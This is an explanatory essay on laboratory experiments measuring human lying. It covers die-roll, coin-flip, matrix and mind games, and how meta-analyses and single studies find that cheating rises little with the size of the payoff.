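# Stakes and lying: why cheating barely rises with the payoff, and what changes when a lie cannot be exposed

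## How can an experiment measure a lie that nobody sees?

Economists and psychologists study dishonesty by giving people a chance to lie for money. In a common kind of experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and receives a payment that depends on the report, which nobody checks. Researchers have run hundreds of these experiments since the mid-2000s, and, oddly, raising the payment changes the amount of lying very little. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, proposed that larger sums also make people more afraid of exposure, which offsets the added temptation. In a version where nobody could ever establish that a participant had lied, they found that lying did rise with the payment. Judging their explanation requires some care about how lying is measured, because most of the evidence comes from counting lies that no one saw.

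No one can catch a lie about the die roll, so a person who cares only about money would report whichever number pays most. Gneezy, in *Deception* (2005), contrasted this "homo economicus" of economic theory with St Augustine, who held that every lie is a sin. Participants of the first kind would all claim the top payoff, while only about one in six strict Augustinians would. Real participants fall in between, lying less than the standard economic model predicts.

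### The die roll in Zurich

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced the die-roll design that later experiments adapted in *Lies in Disguise* (2008). Between 2004 and 2007, they ended other experiments at a computer laboratory in Zurich with a task that took less than ten minutes. Each student received a die and read on the screen that a roll would determine the payment for filling in a questionnaire. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs (a franc was worth about 80 US cents), and a 6 paid nothing. The student rolled, remembered the number, and typed it in.

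Much of the design was meant to make it obvious to students that nobody could see their first roll. The experimenters stayed out of the room. The instructions invited students to roll as often as they liked, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so the number left face up on the desk didn't show what the first roll had been. Students who wanted to lie could also report a number from a later roll, which may be easier than inventing one. Every screen repeated that only the first roll counted, so a student who reported a later one could hardly claim to have misunderstood.

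In a *cheating game*, a participant privately sees a random outcome, such as a die roll, and is paid according to what they report. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond note in *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2019) that a researcher cannot tell whether any individual report is truthful, but can judge the reports of a group. This is possible because we know how often a fair die lands on each number. The 389 students who took part in the basic version for the first time reported as follows.

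| Payoff claimed (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share if all are honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Share of the 389 reports | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Value on the standardized report | −1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi drew three estimates from the middle row. Someone who claims zero is presumably telling the truth, and honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so the honest share of the group is about six times 6.4%, or 39%. This is an upper limit if a few people falsely claimed zero. The maximum was claimed by 35%, about 18 percentage points more than chance. Multiplying that excess by 6/5, to include the money-maximisers who really did roll a 5, gives at most 22% who would claim the top payoff whatever they rolled. Another 27% claimed 4 francs, also well above chance,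 which suggests that some people lied but claimed a franc less than the maximum.

These estimates are rough because they rest on the few people who reported zero. There were 25 such students behind the 39% figure, and only five behind a second estimate of 27%, which covers the 111 people who took part again. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also compared the repeat participants' two reports. Those who reported 0 to 3 francs the second time had reported a roughly even spread of payoffs the first time, as honest people would, and scaling up from them gives an honest share of at least 35%. Since the two methods give different results for much the same people, I would read either as "about a third".

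Modest claims may also have little to do with honesty. To check, the experimenters gave 34 students the same menu of payoffs without a die, so they could take 5 francs without lying. Twenty-nine took the 5 francs and five took less. The group was small, but the result suggests that a few people hold back for some other reason, such as not wanting to look greedy.

### From reports to a rate of lying

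Comparing experiments that pay in francs, dollars and cents requires a common scale. The *standardized report* puts the average payoff from honest reporting at 0 and the case where everyone claims the maximum at +1. Write $m$ for the average payoff claimed, $t$ for the average that honest reports would produce, and $t_{\max}$ for the highest possible payoff. When $m$ is at least $t$,

$$\text{standardized report} = \frac{m-t}{t_{\max}-t}.$$

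When people claim less than honesty would produce, the denominator becomes $t - t_{\min}$, the distance from the honest average down to the lowest payoff, and the scale runs down to −1. In Zurich the honest average was 2.5 francs, so a claim of 4 francs scores (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. The other five values in the table are calculated the same way. The 389 students claimed 3.52 francs on average, which gives a score of 0.41. Tripling every payoff does not change the six values, so if the average score changes, the reports have changed.

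An average score cannot show how many people lied or how large their lies were, because the two can vary separately. Suppose everyone in one group adds one franc to the true payoff, except those who already have the maximum. In a second group, a third of people always claim the maximum and the rest are honest. Both groups score 0.33, but about 83% of the first group lied, each by a little, while 28% of the second group lied, many of them by a lot. Only the full distribution of reports has a chance of telling these cases apart.

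Many experiments avoid the problem by allowing only two payoffs. In the cheating game of Kajackaite and Gneezy, a participant who reported a 5 received a fixed sum, which was $1, $5, $20 or $50 depending on the group, and any other number paid nothing. If nobody with a winning roll denies it, the reported wins consist of the real winners plus the losers who lied. With a chance $p$ of winning and a fraction $\lambda$ of losers who lie, the share of reported wins is $w = p + (1-p)\lambda$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the *implied share of liars*:

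$$\lambda = \frac{w-p}{1-p}.$$

At $20, 33% of participants claimed the one-in-six outcome. That is about 25 of the 75 people in that group, whereas a fair die would have produced 12.5 winners on average. The surplus of 12.5 came from the 62.5 people expected to lose, which is 20% of them. Subtracting 17 from 33 would give 16%, which is too low as a measure of willingness to lie because it counts the real winners, who were never tempted, among the people who resisted temptation.

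Chance has a large effect on results from groups this small. Kajackaite and Gneezy chose groups of 75 to have about an 84% probability of detecting that some people had lied if 30% claimed to have won. Detecting a difference between two groups that both contain liars is harder. A rough 95% interval around the 20% in the worked case runs from 7% to 33%, so even a sizeable change between payoffs could go undetected.

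When there are two payoffs and reported wins exceed chance, the implied share of liars equals the standardized report. It doesn't measure the size of lies, because the experimenter has fixed that size by letting a loser claim only the whole prize or none of it. Someone who would report a 3 as a 4, but not a 1 as a 5, has no small lie to tell and so appears honest.

This means comparisons between tasks can easily mislead. The research-methods blog Data Colada discussed one from a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), in which 52% of people lied in "die-roll tasks" and 30% in "coin-flip tasks". The labels refer to the number of possible outcomes, so a game with a die and only two payoffs counts as a coin flip. That gap could arise simply because tasks with more outcomes leave room for small lies.

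### Other tasks, and who could find out

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), a meta-analysis, covers four families of task. The simplest is the *coin-flip task*, in which a participant tosses a coin in private and is paid for reporting one of the two sides. If 75% report the winning side, this implies that half of those who lost the toss lied. Half the participants can be expected to win honestly, though, and their reports don't show what they would have done if they had lost. With a one-in-six chance of winning, five-sixths of participants would face the temptation to lie.

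In the *matrix task*, participants search grids of twelve numbers for the pair that adds up to exactly 10.00. When time runs out, they count their own solutions and pay themselves for each. Because the distribution of skill is unknown, the experimenter needs another way to determine the true scores. One method is to mark a control group's answers and compare their average score with the average the other participants report. Another is to print a hidden identification code that links each worksheet to the participant's claim, which exposes individual false reports without the participants knowing. Gerlach and colleagues caution that some false reports will be honest mistakes, because people miscount or wrongly believe they have found a pair.

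In the *sender–receiver game*, the sender learns what two options, A and B, would pay each participant. The sender then tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which option will earn the receiver more money, and the receiver chooses without seeing the payoffs. The experimenter knows who sent a false message. But the rules explicitly present the false message as an option, whereas a participant in a die-roll task has to notice the opportunity to lie. The receiver also usually loses what the sender gains, so a truthful sender may be averse to lying or may just not want to hurt anyone. And some senders tell the truth because they expect the receiver not to believe them.

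An *observed game* has the same rules as the cheating game, but the experimenter records the random draw, for instance by having a computer generate and store it. The experimenter can later compare each report with the actual draw.

In the *mind game*, only the participant can know whether a report is a lie. In Kajackaite and Gneezy's version, a participant privately thinks of a number from 1 to 6, rolls a die, and reports whether the two match. Only a "Yes" is paid. Because the die is fair, the chance of a match is one in six whichever number the participant chooses, so the formula for the implied share of liars still works. The order of the steps can affect how much people cheat, even though nobody can enforce it. In *Cheating in Mind Games* (2013), Jiang compared two versions that differed only in that order and found a significant difference in cheating.

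| Task | Who else could establish that a particular report was false? | Who usually pays for the lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating game, coin-flip task | Nobody, unless someone saw the roll or toss | The experimenter |
| Matrix task with a control group | Nobody, provided the worksheet is gone | The experimenter |
| Matrix task with a hidden code | The experimenter, unknown to the participant | The experimenter |
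| Observed game | The experimenter | The experimenter |
| Sender–receiver game | The experimenter | The receiver |
| Mind game | Nobody | The experimenter |

The last column shows a convention that researchers can change. Kajackaite and Gneezy ran a second mind game in which answering "Yes" took the prize away from another participant. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran a die roll in which another student received whatever was left of the 5 francs.

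The middle column shows the *observability of the lie*, meaning whether anyone other than the liar could establish that this particular report was false. It has three levels. In an observed game, the outcome is recorded. In an ordinary cheating game, there is no record, but the outcome is a physical event, such as a die roll, so a wary participant can suspect a hidden camera or a loaded die despite the experimenter's sincere assurances. In a mind game, a camera could record the die but not the number the participant had in mind, so it could not expose a lie.

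Participants can be wrong about whether their lies are observable. In the matrix task, a hidden code makes a lie fully observable to the experimenter while the liar feels safe. One Zurich variant hid even the report. Students took their winnings in coins from an envelope, sealed the remaining coins in a second envelope, and dropped it anonymously into a box by the door, so the experimenter could not tell who had claimed what. In the comparison group, students left the envelope on their desks, which revealed their claims but not their rolls.

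### What the money has to outweigh

The *stake* is how much more a participant earns by lying successfully than by telling the truth, so it can differ from the advertised prize. In Kajackaite and Gneezy's $20 game, the stake is $20 for a participant who missed the winning number and nothing for one who rolled it. In the original Zurich game, it ranged from 5 francs for a student who rolled a 6 to 1 franc for one who rolled a 4. An experimenter can raise the stake by paying more for the false report or less for the true one.

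Against the stake, Kajackaite and Gneezy set two kinds of cost. The *intrinsic lying cost* is what a person would give up to avoid lying even if nobody could find out. It is infinite for Augustine, zero for homo economicus, and presumably somewhere in between for most people. The *exposure concern* is the expected discomfort or penalty from being identified as a liar. It depends on how likely the person thinks exposure is, and Kajackaite and Gneezy assume that it also grows with the money gained. On this account a person lies when

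$$\text{stake} > \text{intrinsic lying cost} + \text{exposure concern}.$$

An ordinary cheating game shows only whether the stake outweighed a person's intrinsic aversion to lying and concern about exposure combined. If reports stay flat as the prize goes up, people's aversion to lying may be so strong or so weak that the extra money makes no difference, or their concern about exposure may have risen with the prize. The ordinary game cannot distinguish these explanations. The mind game is meant to do so by bringing the concern about exposure close to zero and then raising the stake again.

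## How much does lying rise with the payoff across the published studies?

Lying rises very little with the payoff, judging by the largest collection of cheating games. Abeler and colleagues pooled 90 studies with 429 treatments (groups of participants who faced the same rules), in which 44,390 people in 47 countries made 270,616 reports. The average standardized report was 0.234, on a scale where 0 is the average if everyone reports honestly and 1 is the maximum, so participants passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

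That average counts every report once, so it gives more weight to experiments in which each person reported many times, and people in those experiments claim less. Counting each person once raises the average to 0.321. On either figure, people left most of the available money unclaimed.

Abeler and colleagues measured the stake as the gap between the highest and lowest payoff on offer, in 2015 US dollars adjusted for local prices. If only some participants were paid their winnings, they reduced the stake in proportion, so a $10 prize paid to one participant in ten counted as $1. The measure is only a rough guide to temptation, because it assigns everyone in a game the largest possible stake, including people whose roll leaves them little to gain by lying. Stakes ranged from a few cents to $50, and the average participant faced $4.48.

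Abeler and colleagues then estimated in two ways how much the standardized report changes when the stake goes up by a dollar. The estimates were −0.005 and +0.003.

### Comparing studies, and comparing groups within a study

The estimate of −0.005 comes from a *between-study comparison*, which compares results from studies with different payoffs after adjusting for other differences the researchers recorded, such as the country, the type of random draw and whether the participants were students. Suppose one laboratory offers students $2 and gets a standardized report of 0.4, while a team elsewhere offers shoppers $20 and gets 0.3. Students generally claim more than other people do, by about 0.10 in this collection. That alone would account for the gap, so the lower report need not mean that the larger sum made people more honest.

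A *within-study comparison* uses only studies in which the same researchers offered different stakes to different groups. Anything peculiar to the laboratory or its participants then affects all the groups alike, so it doesn't bias the comparison. The estimate of +0.003 comes from the eleven studies that qualified, which included 94 treatments and 7,896 people.

The within-study figure is the better guide to how money affects lying, because researchers usually assign people to the groups at random. But Abeler and colleagues point out that a team that varies the stake and finds no effect may have trouble publishing, in which case the published studies would exaggerate the effect. The between-study comparison suffers less from this bias, since most of the studies it draws on were not about stakes. The bias is probably smaller here than in most fields, because a finding that lying does not change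 with the stake contradicts the standard economic model and is therefore worth publishing. Gerlach and colleagues cite several published papers that report this result.

The 11 studies may also be unrepresentative. To check how much this could matter, Abeler and colleagues repeated the between-study estimate on 10,000 random draws of 94 treatments from the full 429. The estimate was above +0.003 in 28% of the draws, so the two estimates could differ in sign simply because they use different sets of experiments. Abeler and colleagues consider both estimates informative but prefer the between-study one for describing the average effect across the literature.

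Both estimates are less precise than the sample size suggests. The between-study estimate has a standard error of 0.001 if participants are treated as independent, but 0.003 if the calculation allows for similarities among people in the same study. The larger error gives a 95% interval of about −0.011 to +0.001, which includes zero. For the within-study estimate, Abeler and colleagues report only the standard error that treats participants as independent, 0.001, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.005. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because this estimate comes from only 11 studies.

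The slope of +0.003 is a change per dollar, so it comes to +0.15 over $50. In a game with two payoffs, that would mean another 15 liars among every 100 people who lost, or anywhere from 5 to 25 given the interval above. The gap between men's and women's standardized reports is smaller, with men's higher by 0.057. But at the stakes most experiments use, the slope has very little effect. Doubling the average stake of $4.48 would add 0.013, far too little to detect with groups of 75. Raising the average report from 0.234 to 1 would take about $255 more, if the line stayed straight that far beyond the data.

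The relationship between stakes and lying may not be linear. A linear estimate treats the step from $1 to $2 as equal to the step from $49 to $50, though few people would feel them to be the same. Taken literally, the between-study slope would bring average claims down to the honest level at a stake of around $50, which is hard to believe. Abeler and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't assume a straight line, sorting the experiments with six equally likely outcomes into four bands by stake and comparing the reports. The patterns barely differed, and in every band people claimed the second-highest payoff more often than chance would produce. But the average stake across the whole collection was under $5, so even the top band probably contains few large sums.

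### Does the task make a difference?

Gerlach and colleagues appear to disagree, since their abstract lists reward size among the factors that dishonesty depends on. Their meta-analysis uses 558 experiments (the abstract gives 565) from 130 articles. Many are cheating games that Abeler and colleagues also used. The main additions are sender–receiver games and matrix tasks.

Gerlach and colleagues estimated how the standardized report varies with the most a participant could gain by lying, while adjusting for the setting, the type of participant and several features of the design. With all four tasks together, the effect of an extra dollar rounds to zero. Separate estimates for each task look like this, where one percentage point equals 0.01 on the standardized report:

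| Task | Experiments | Change per extra dollar (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | 165 | about +1 | 0.45 |
| Coin-flip task | 163 | +0.46 | 0.17 |
| Die-roll task | 129 | about 0 | 0.20 |
| Matrix task | 101 | about 0 | 0.05 |

In these units, the within-study estimate from Abeler and colleagues is +0.3 points, about the same as the coin-flip estimate. One team described a slope of this size as hardly any change, while the other listed it as an effect because it was statistically significant. The die-roll result is also consistent with a true slope of 0.3, because its standard error is 0.20. Only the matrix task gives an estimate precise enough to rule out a slope of that size.

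The sender–receiver game has the steepest slope, but its +1 is the effect of raising the sender's gain without raising the receiver's loss. In the same analysis, false messages fall by about 1 point for each extra dollar the receiver loses by believing the lie. The receiver usually loses what the sender gains, so a higher stake raises both amounts and the two effects mostly cancel.

Gerlach and colleagues also looked separately at 33 studies that randomly assigned people to a higher or lower reward and kept everything else the same. The groups offered the higher reward lied more in sender–receiver games, but not in the other three tasks. Those three include the coin-flip task, so much of the +0.46 in the table must come from other differences between experiments.

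Researchers had also raised rewards by more in sender–receiver games than in the other tasks, which alone could explain why only those games showed an effect. Gerlach and colleagues tested whether bigger raises produced bigger changes in lying, but neither the ratio of the higher reward to the lower nor the difference in dollars predicted the change. They concluded that something besides the size of the reward affected lying in sender–receiver games, but did not determine what it was. This conclusion is less secure than the finding that better-paid senders lied more, because a comparison of 33 noisy differences could easily miss a real relationship.

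In randomised studies of coin flips and die rolls, one meta-analysis finds no effect and the other finds a slope of +0.003. The two teams estimated slightly different quantities. Gerlach and colleagues averaged the difference between the high-paid and low-paid groups, regardless of the size of the raise. If a typical raise is $4, a slope of 0.3 points per dollar produces a difference of 1.2 points, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. Abeler and colleagues estimated the change per dollar, which gives far more weight to the few studies with large raises.

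### When people lie together

Groups seem to respond to money more clearly than individuals do. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 treatments with 10,923 participants. In each treatment, two or more people could misreport, and at least one person's earnings depended on what the others reported. In the most common task, one member of a pair privately rolls a die and announces the result. After hearing it, the partner rolls another die and announces that result. Both earn money only if the numbers match, and higher matches pay more. Groups lied more where the financial incentive was higher. The stakes ranged from $0.25 to $50 and averaged $15.74 per treatment, well above the level in most individual experiments.

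Leib and colleagues tested three predictions about how the size of the prize affects lying. If people follow what they call narrow self-interest, the prize shouldn't matter, because everyone already lies as much as possible. If people mainly want to appear honest to themselves and others, a larger prize should reduce lying, since a more profitable lie is harder to square with that image. If they want to help their partners, a larger prize should increase lying. Lying did increase, which Leib and colleagues read as support for the wish to help. But a larger prize also pays the liar more, so someone who moderately dislikes lying and cares nothing for the partner would also lie more. The result counts only against the version of self-interest in which people don't mind lying at all, and the individual experiments had already counted against that.

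The group data also show how misleading raw comparisons between experiments can be. Leib and colleagues divided the tasks by how the group decides:

| How the group decides | Average stake | Average standardized report | Treatments in which experimenters deceived participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint report | $12.72 | 43% | 23% |
| Separate reports at the same time | $23.41 | 25% | 70% |
| Separate reports, one after another | $12.30 | 38% | 0% |

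In the first two columns of numbers, groups appear more honest when the pay is higher, but the well-paid treatments differ in other ways too. One obvious difference is deception by the experimenters, because participants who suspect a trick may think someone is watching. Leib and colleagues estimated the effect of incentives from data on 3,766 individual groups in 99 of the treatments, using a model that allowed each article and each treatment its own baseline. Their finding is therefore more reliable than the averages in the table, although it still rests partly on comparisons between experiments that differ in more than the money.

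### Forty-eight experiments with one chocolate

Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) raise a more basic objection to pooling in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada. They argue that an average over many experiments depends on which experiments researchers happened to run, so it tells us little about any particular cause of lying. They were questioning the gap between coin-flip and die-roll tasks in Gerlach and colleagues' data, but their best example concerns the stake.

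Pascual-Ezama and colleagues asked people in 16 countries to toss a black-and-white coin in private, and gave a Lindt chocolate to those who reported white. They ran three variants in each country, so the meta-analysis counted the paper as 48 of its 163 coin-flip experiments. Only 18% of people lied, possibly because many didn't much want the chocolate. If the paper counted once instead of 48 times, the average share of liars in coin-flip tasks would rise from 30% to 35%.

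The same 48 entries may have skewed the estimated effect of the stake. They combine a very small reward with a low rate of lying, so a line drawn through them and the experiments that paid cash would slope upwards even if nobody lied more for $20 than for $2. The statistical model gives each experiment roughly equal weight, so the chocolate entries make up nearly 30% of the coin-flip evidence. The same paper supplies only about 3% of the participants in Abeler and colleagues' meta-analysis. This may partly explain why the coin-flip slope is positive in one meta-analysis while the between-study slope is negative in the other. Repeating the coin-flip estimate without the chocolate entries would be a simple test.

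Joe and colleagues also examined several experiments in which the meta-analysis had recorded every participant as a liar. In one, 60 students each tossed a coin four times and earned a euro for every tails they reported. Gerlach and colleagues estimated the honest share from the lowest claims, as in the Zurich study, and since nobody reported zero tails, they recorded everyone as a liar. But only about four of the 60 would have got zero tails by chance. The meta-analysis also counted negative estimates of the share of liars as zero, which biases estimates from small samples upwards. In a simulation by Joe and colleagues, completely honest groups of 60 appeared to contain 21.7% liars on average.

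Another of these experiments let people choose between rolling a die in front of the experimenter for €2 and rolling it in private for €1. Anyone who doesn't intend to cheat has little reason to choose the private roll, so unsurprisingly, those who chose it cheated. The 100% figure describes only the 47% of participants who chose the private roll.

In their published reply, Gerlach and colleagues accepted that they should have left out this last experiment and that they had miscoded two conditions from a different paper. They sent the journal a corrected data file. They then recalculated the shares of liars, allowing negative estimates and dropping experiments in which fewer than 20 people could be expected to observe the lowest outcome. This gave 30% for coin-flip tasks and 50% for die-roll tasks, a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 22 in the article. They also noted that their main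 measure was the standardized report, not the share of liars.

The reply deals well with the errors but does not resolve the main objection, as Gerlach and colleagues largely acknowledge. They agree that their averages reflect the particular mix of incentives and participants in past studies, and that controlled experiments are the best way to learn about causes. The specific errors matter less for the estimates of the effect of money, because those estimates use the standardized report. The mix matters a great deal for comparisons between studies but much less for comparisons within a study, where the same researchers would have to offer the chocolate and the cash to similar people.

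### How few people have faced a large stake

Within-study comparisons have a different problem, which is that hardly anyone has offered participants much money. The $50 at the top of the range in Abeler and colleagues' data comes from Kajackaite and Gneezy. This matters because the slope of a line depends most on the points farthest from the middle. In a within-study estimate with groups of equal size, the influence of a study grows with the squared distances of its stakes from their average. Kajackaite and Gneezy's ordinary cheating game had groups at $1, $5, $20 and $50, which average $19, and the squared distances add up to

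$$18^2 + 14^2 + 1^2 + 31^2 = 1{,}482.$$

For a study that compared $1 with $5, the sum is $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. If the groups were the same size, Kajackaite and Gneezy's experiment would have about 185 times as much influence on the slope. Abeler and colleagues don't list the 11 studies behind their within-study estimate, but Kajackaite and Gneezy's experiment meets their criterion. Other studies make up some of the difference because many of their participants reported repeatedly, so the 7,896 people supplied 51,335 reports. Even so, anything the pooled slope implies about stakes of $20 or more must depend heavily on a few groups of about 75 people each.

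About one in six participants in the pooled data played mind games or similar prediction tasks instead of ordinary cheating games. Across studies, standardized reports were about 0.05 higher in these tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance after accounting for similarities among people in the same study. Kajackaite and Gneezy ran the only direct comparison in the collection and found a difference of 0.17.

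If money affects lying in one kind of game and not the other, a single slope fitted to both won't describe either accurately. Suppose that the stake has no effect in ordinary cheating games, and that mind games make up a sixth of the data and cover the same range of stakes. A pooled slope of 0.003 would then correspond to a slope of 0.018 in the mind games, so with an extra $20 at stake, another 36 of every 100 losers would lie.

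## What happened when single experiments raised the payoff?

Most researchers who raised the payoff in an ordinary cheating game found no significant change in lying. A few found that lying rose, or rose and then fell. In sender–receiver games, lying usually rises with the payoff. But some experiments used groups so small that they could have missed a doubling in lying, so a finding of no change is weak evidence until we know how large a change the experiment could have detected.

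### Experiments that found no rise

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled every payoff in one version of their Zurich game, so the top claim earned 15 francs instead of 5. The fraction of students who lied did not change significantly. The researchers left two explanations open: lying may bother people more when more money is at stake, or people may not think about the stakes at all when they decide whether to lie.

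Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) raised the pay per solved matrix in the matrix task from $0.50 to $2, in an experiment described in Kajackaite and Gneezy's review of earlier work. Someone who claimed all 20 matrices would earn $40 instead of $10. Participants over-claimed by about the same amount at both rates. In further experiments, Mazar and colleagues paid $0.10, $0.50, $2.50 or $5 per matrix. Participants over-claimed a little at the two lower rates and not at all at the two higher ones.

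At face value, the second result means that more money made people more honest, and Mazar and colleagues inferred that reluctance to lie grows faster than the gain. But they measured lying by comparing average scores with a control group's, and people differ a good deal in how many matrices they can solve. That variation could easily hide a small amount of lying at $5, even though the average showed none.

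Weisel and Shalvi (2015) doubled the payoffs in the paired die-roll task, where two people earn money only if their reports match. Many pairs lied, but they did not lie more often for the larger payoffs. Doubling is a modest change, though, and Leib and colleagues, who found that groups lie more for more money, looked at a far wider range of stakes.

*Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* (Le Maux, Masclet and Necker, 2021) lists four more papers that found no relationship between payoffs and lying in games without a receiver. In its own experiment, where the computer recorded participants' draws, people lied less at the highest payoffs.

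### What 75 people per group can reveal

Consider an experimenter who compares two stakes in a game with a one-in-six chance of winning, with 75 people at each stake. Suppose 20% of losers lie at the lower stake, so that 33% of the group claim the prize. Write $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the shares of reported wins at the lower and higher stakes, and $n$ for the number of people in each group. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of

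$$w_2-w_1 = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{w_1(1-w_1)+w_2(1-w_2)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 75 people per group, the equation gives $w_2 = 0.555$, so reported wins have to rise by 22 percentage points. This means the implied share of liars has to rise by 27 points, from 20% to 47%.

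The next table repeats the calculation for larger groups and for a coin toss. In each case 20% of losers lie at the lower stake, and the entries give the share who would have to lie at the higher stake.

| People per group | Die with one winning number | Coin with one winning side |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 47% | 61% |
| 250 | 35% | 44% |
| 500 | 30% | 37% |
| 1,600 | 26% | 30% |

The coin does worse because fewer participants lose and face the temptation to lie.

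An experiment with 75 people per group would miss a rise in the true share of liars from 20% to 30% about four times in five. The pooled within-study slope of +0.003 implies an even smaller rise, about six extra liars per 100 losers when the prize goes from $1 to $20. Detecting that would take around 1,600 people at each stake. Testing more stakes helps only a little. A straight line fitted through the four groups in Kajackaite and Gneezy's ordinary game has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 24 percentage points between $1 and $50.

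To claim that the stake has no effect, a researcher needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any rise that would matter. Two groups of 75 are too small for that. Even if exactly 33% of each group claimed the prize, the 95% interval for the change in the share of liars would run from a fall of 18 percentage points to a rise of 18. That would rule out most people starting to lie when the stake was raised, but not a tenth of them doing so.

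### Ten coin tosses and a mother's birthday

In *High stakes*, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test with 2,015 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant played ten rounds of a mind game with a coin instead of a die. Depending on the group, a match paid 1 cent, 5 cents, 50 cents or $5, so the most a participant could claim ranged from 10 cents to $50. The study took about ten minutes, and the median worker on the site had been willing to work for about $1.40 an hour.

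Participants cheated in this experiment, but were no more likely to do so when the stakes were higher. Rahwan and colleagues describe cheating as "largely insensitive to stake size", although the article's full title includes the phrase "a little more cheating".

With about 500 people per group and ten tosses each, this experiment is far better evidence of a flat response than a comparison of groups of 75. If the number of matches people claimed had a standard deviation of 2 (honest tossing alone would produce 1.6), the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a match between two groups, or 0.07 on the standardized report. The group size was chosen to study how cheating relates to how moral people felt afterwards, which a pilot study had suggested would take about 460 people per group, as Rahwan (2022) explains in *Dishonesty*, the doctoral thesis that reprints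 the article.

The stakes were lower than the stated payoffs, however. Rahwan and colleagues compared each participant's claimed matches with those of another participant chosen at random. Those who had claimed at least as many as the other person entered a lottery that paid one in five of them. For someone already sure of entering, a false match in the $5 group therefore added only $1 to expected earnings. The comparison also gave everyone a reason to claim more matches, whatever each match was worth.

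The mind game produced a flat response, although Kajackaite and Gneezy found that lying rises with the stake in this kind of game. The repetition may explain the difference. Nobody can disprove a single claimed match, but an honest person has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten matches out of ten, so a participant who claims all ten looks like a liar. Rahwan and colleagues had expected cheating to rise with the stakes, but they write in a footnote that they realised only later that a repeated mind game was unlikely to produce this.

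They also report that people who resisted cheating in the $50 group later gave a smaller fraction of their winnings to charity. They interpret this as moral licensing, in which people who have just behaved well feel entitled to behave a little worse. If that is right, the larger sum tempted people who still stayed honest. But people may also give a smaller percentage of a large sum because the gift is already large. Giving away 10% of $50 amounts to $5, while someone with 10 cents can give at most 10 cents.

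von Loessl, Bühren and colleagues (2024), in *Would you lie about your mother's birthday?*, raised the stakes further on paper. In an online survey of German household decision-makers, they asked for the participant's mother's date of birth and paid more for later days in the month. One group received 50 cents per day of the month plus 10 cents per month of the year, up to €16.70. Another received ten times as much, up to €167. In both groups, only one participant in ten was actually paid. Someone whose mother was born on the 15th could therefore gain €8 or €80 by reporting the 31st, which is worth 80 cents or €8 after allowing for the chance of payment.

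The average reported day was 15.67 among the 221 people offered the lower amounts and 15.60 among the 119 offered the higher amounts. Honest answers would average about 15.73. In the higher-paid group, eight people gave the 30th or 31st, barely more than expected from real birthdays. Hardly anyone lied in either group, so the experiment shows that €167 was not enough to make people start lying about their mothers' birthdays. It is weaker evidence about games where many people already lie. The comparison is also not very precise, because a rough 95% interval for the effect of the higher payoff runs from −0.13 to +0.12 on the standardized report.

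Some participants may not have worked out what a lie would earn. Another group with the lower payoffs saw their payment calculated as they entered the date, and 10.7% of them reported the 30th or 31st, compared with 5.4% of those who saw only the formula. The difference was not significant in every test that von Loessl and colleagues ran, but it suggests that cheating may have failed to rise with the payoff in some experiments because participants hadn't calculated what they could gain.

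### Rises, humps and reactions that cancel

In *The wages of dishonesty*, Balasubramanian, Bennett and Pierce (2017) offered online workers in India a bonus for each head they reported from six simultaneous coin tosses. Dishonesty increased as the bonus rose from $0.50 to $3 per head, then declined as it rose to $5. At $5 per head, participants could earn more than their average daily wage. A participant who tossed three heads and claimed six would gain $1.50 at $0.50 per head, $9 at $3 and $15 at $5. These sums are smaller than the $50 prize that Kajackaite and Gneezy offered students in San Diego, but they probably meant more to the participants.

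When lying rises and then falls as the payoff grows, experiments that test only two payoffs can contradict each other. An experiment comparing $0.50 with $3 would find that more money increases lying, one comparing $3 with $5 would find the opposite, and one comparing payoffs on either side of the peak might find no difference. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the decline to smaller lies, such as claiming five heads instead of six, so it need not mean that fewer people lied. They suggest that people judge their earnings against a reference amount, and that the discomfort of a lie grows faster than its size.

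People may also react to money in opposite ways. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) ran two experiments in which each participant played repeated rounds of a die-roll game at different stakes, some above €100. Because each person faced both small and large sums, the researchers could look for changes in individual behaviour that a comparison of separate groups would miss. Le Maux and colleagues report that some people did not respond to the payoff, some lied more as it rose, and others lied less. Rahwan notes that, on average, lying showed almost no increase.

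Suppose that 40 of 100 losers lie for $1. Twenty of them would lie for any amount, while the other 20 are comfortable lying for $1 but not for $50. Another 20 people wouldn't bother to lie for $1 but would for $50. Forty people lie at either stake, so an experimenter who assigned separate groups to $1 and $50 would see no difference in the rate of lying, even though 40 of every 100 people would behave differently at the other stake.

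This is strong reason not to read a flat average as indifference to money. The size of each group is harder to establish. Someone who rolls well by luck in the high-stakes rounds looks like a person who lies more for more money, so any classification has to allow for chance. People who see several stakes in succession may also compare them, which people offered a single prize cannot do.

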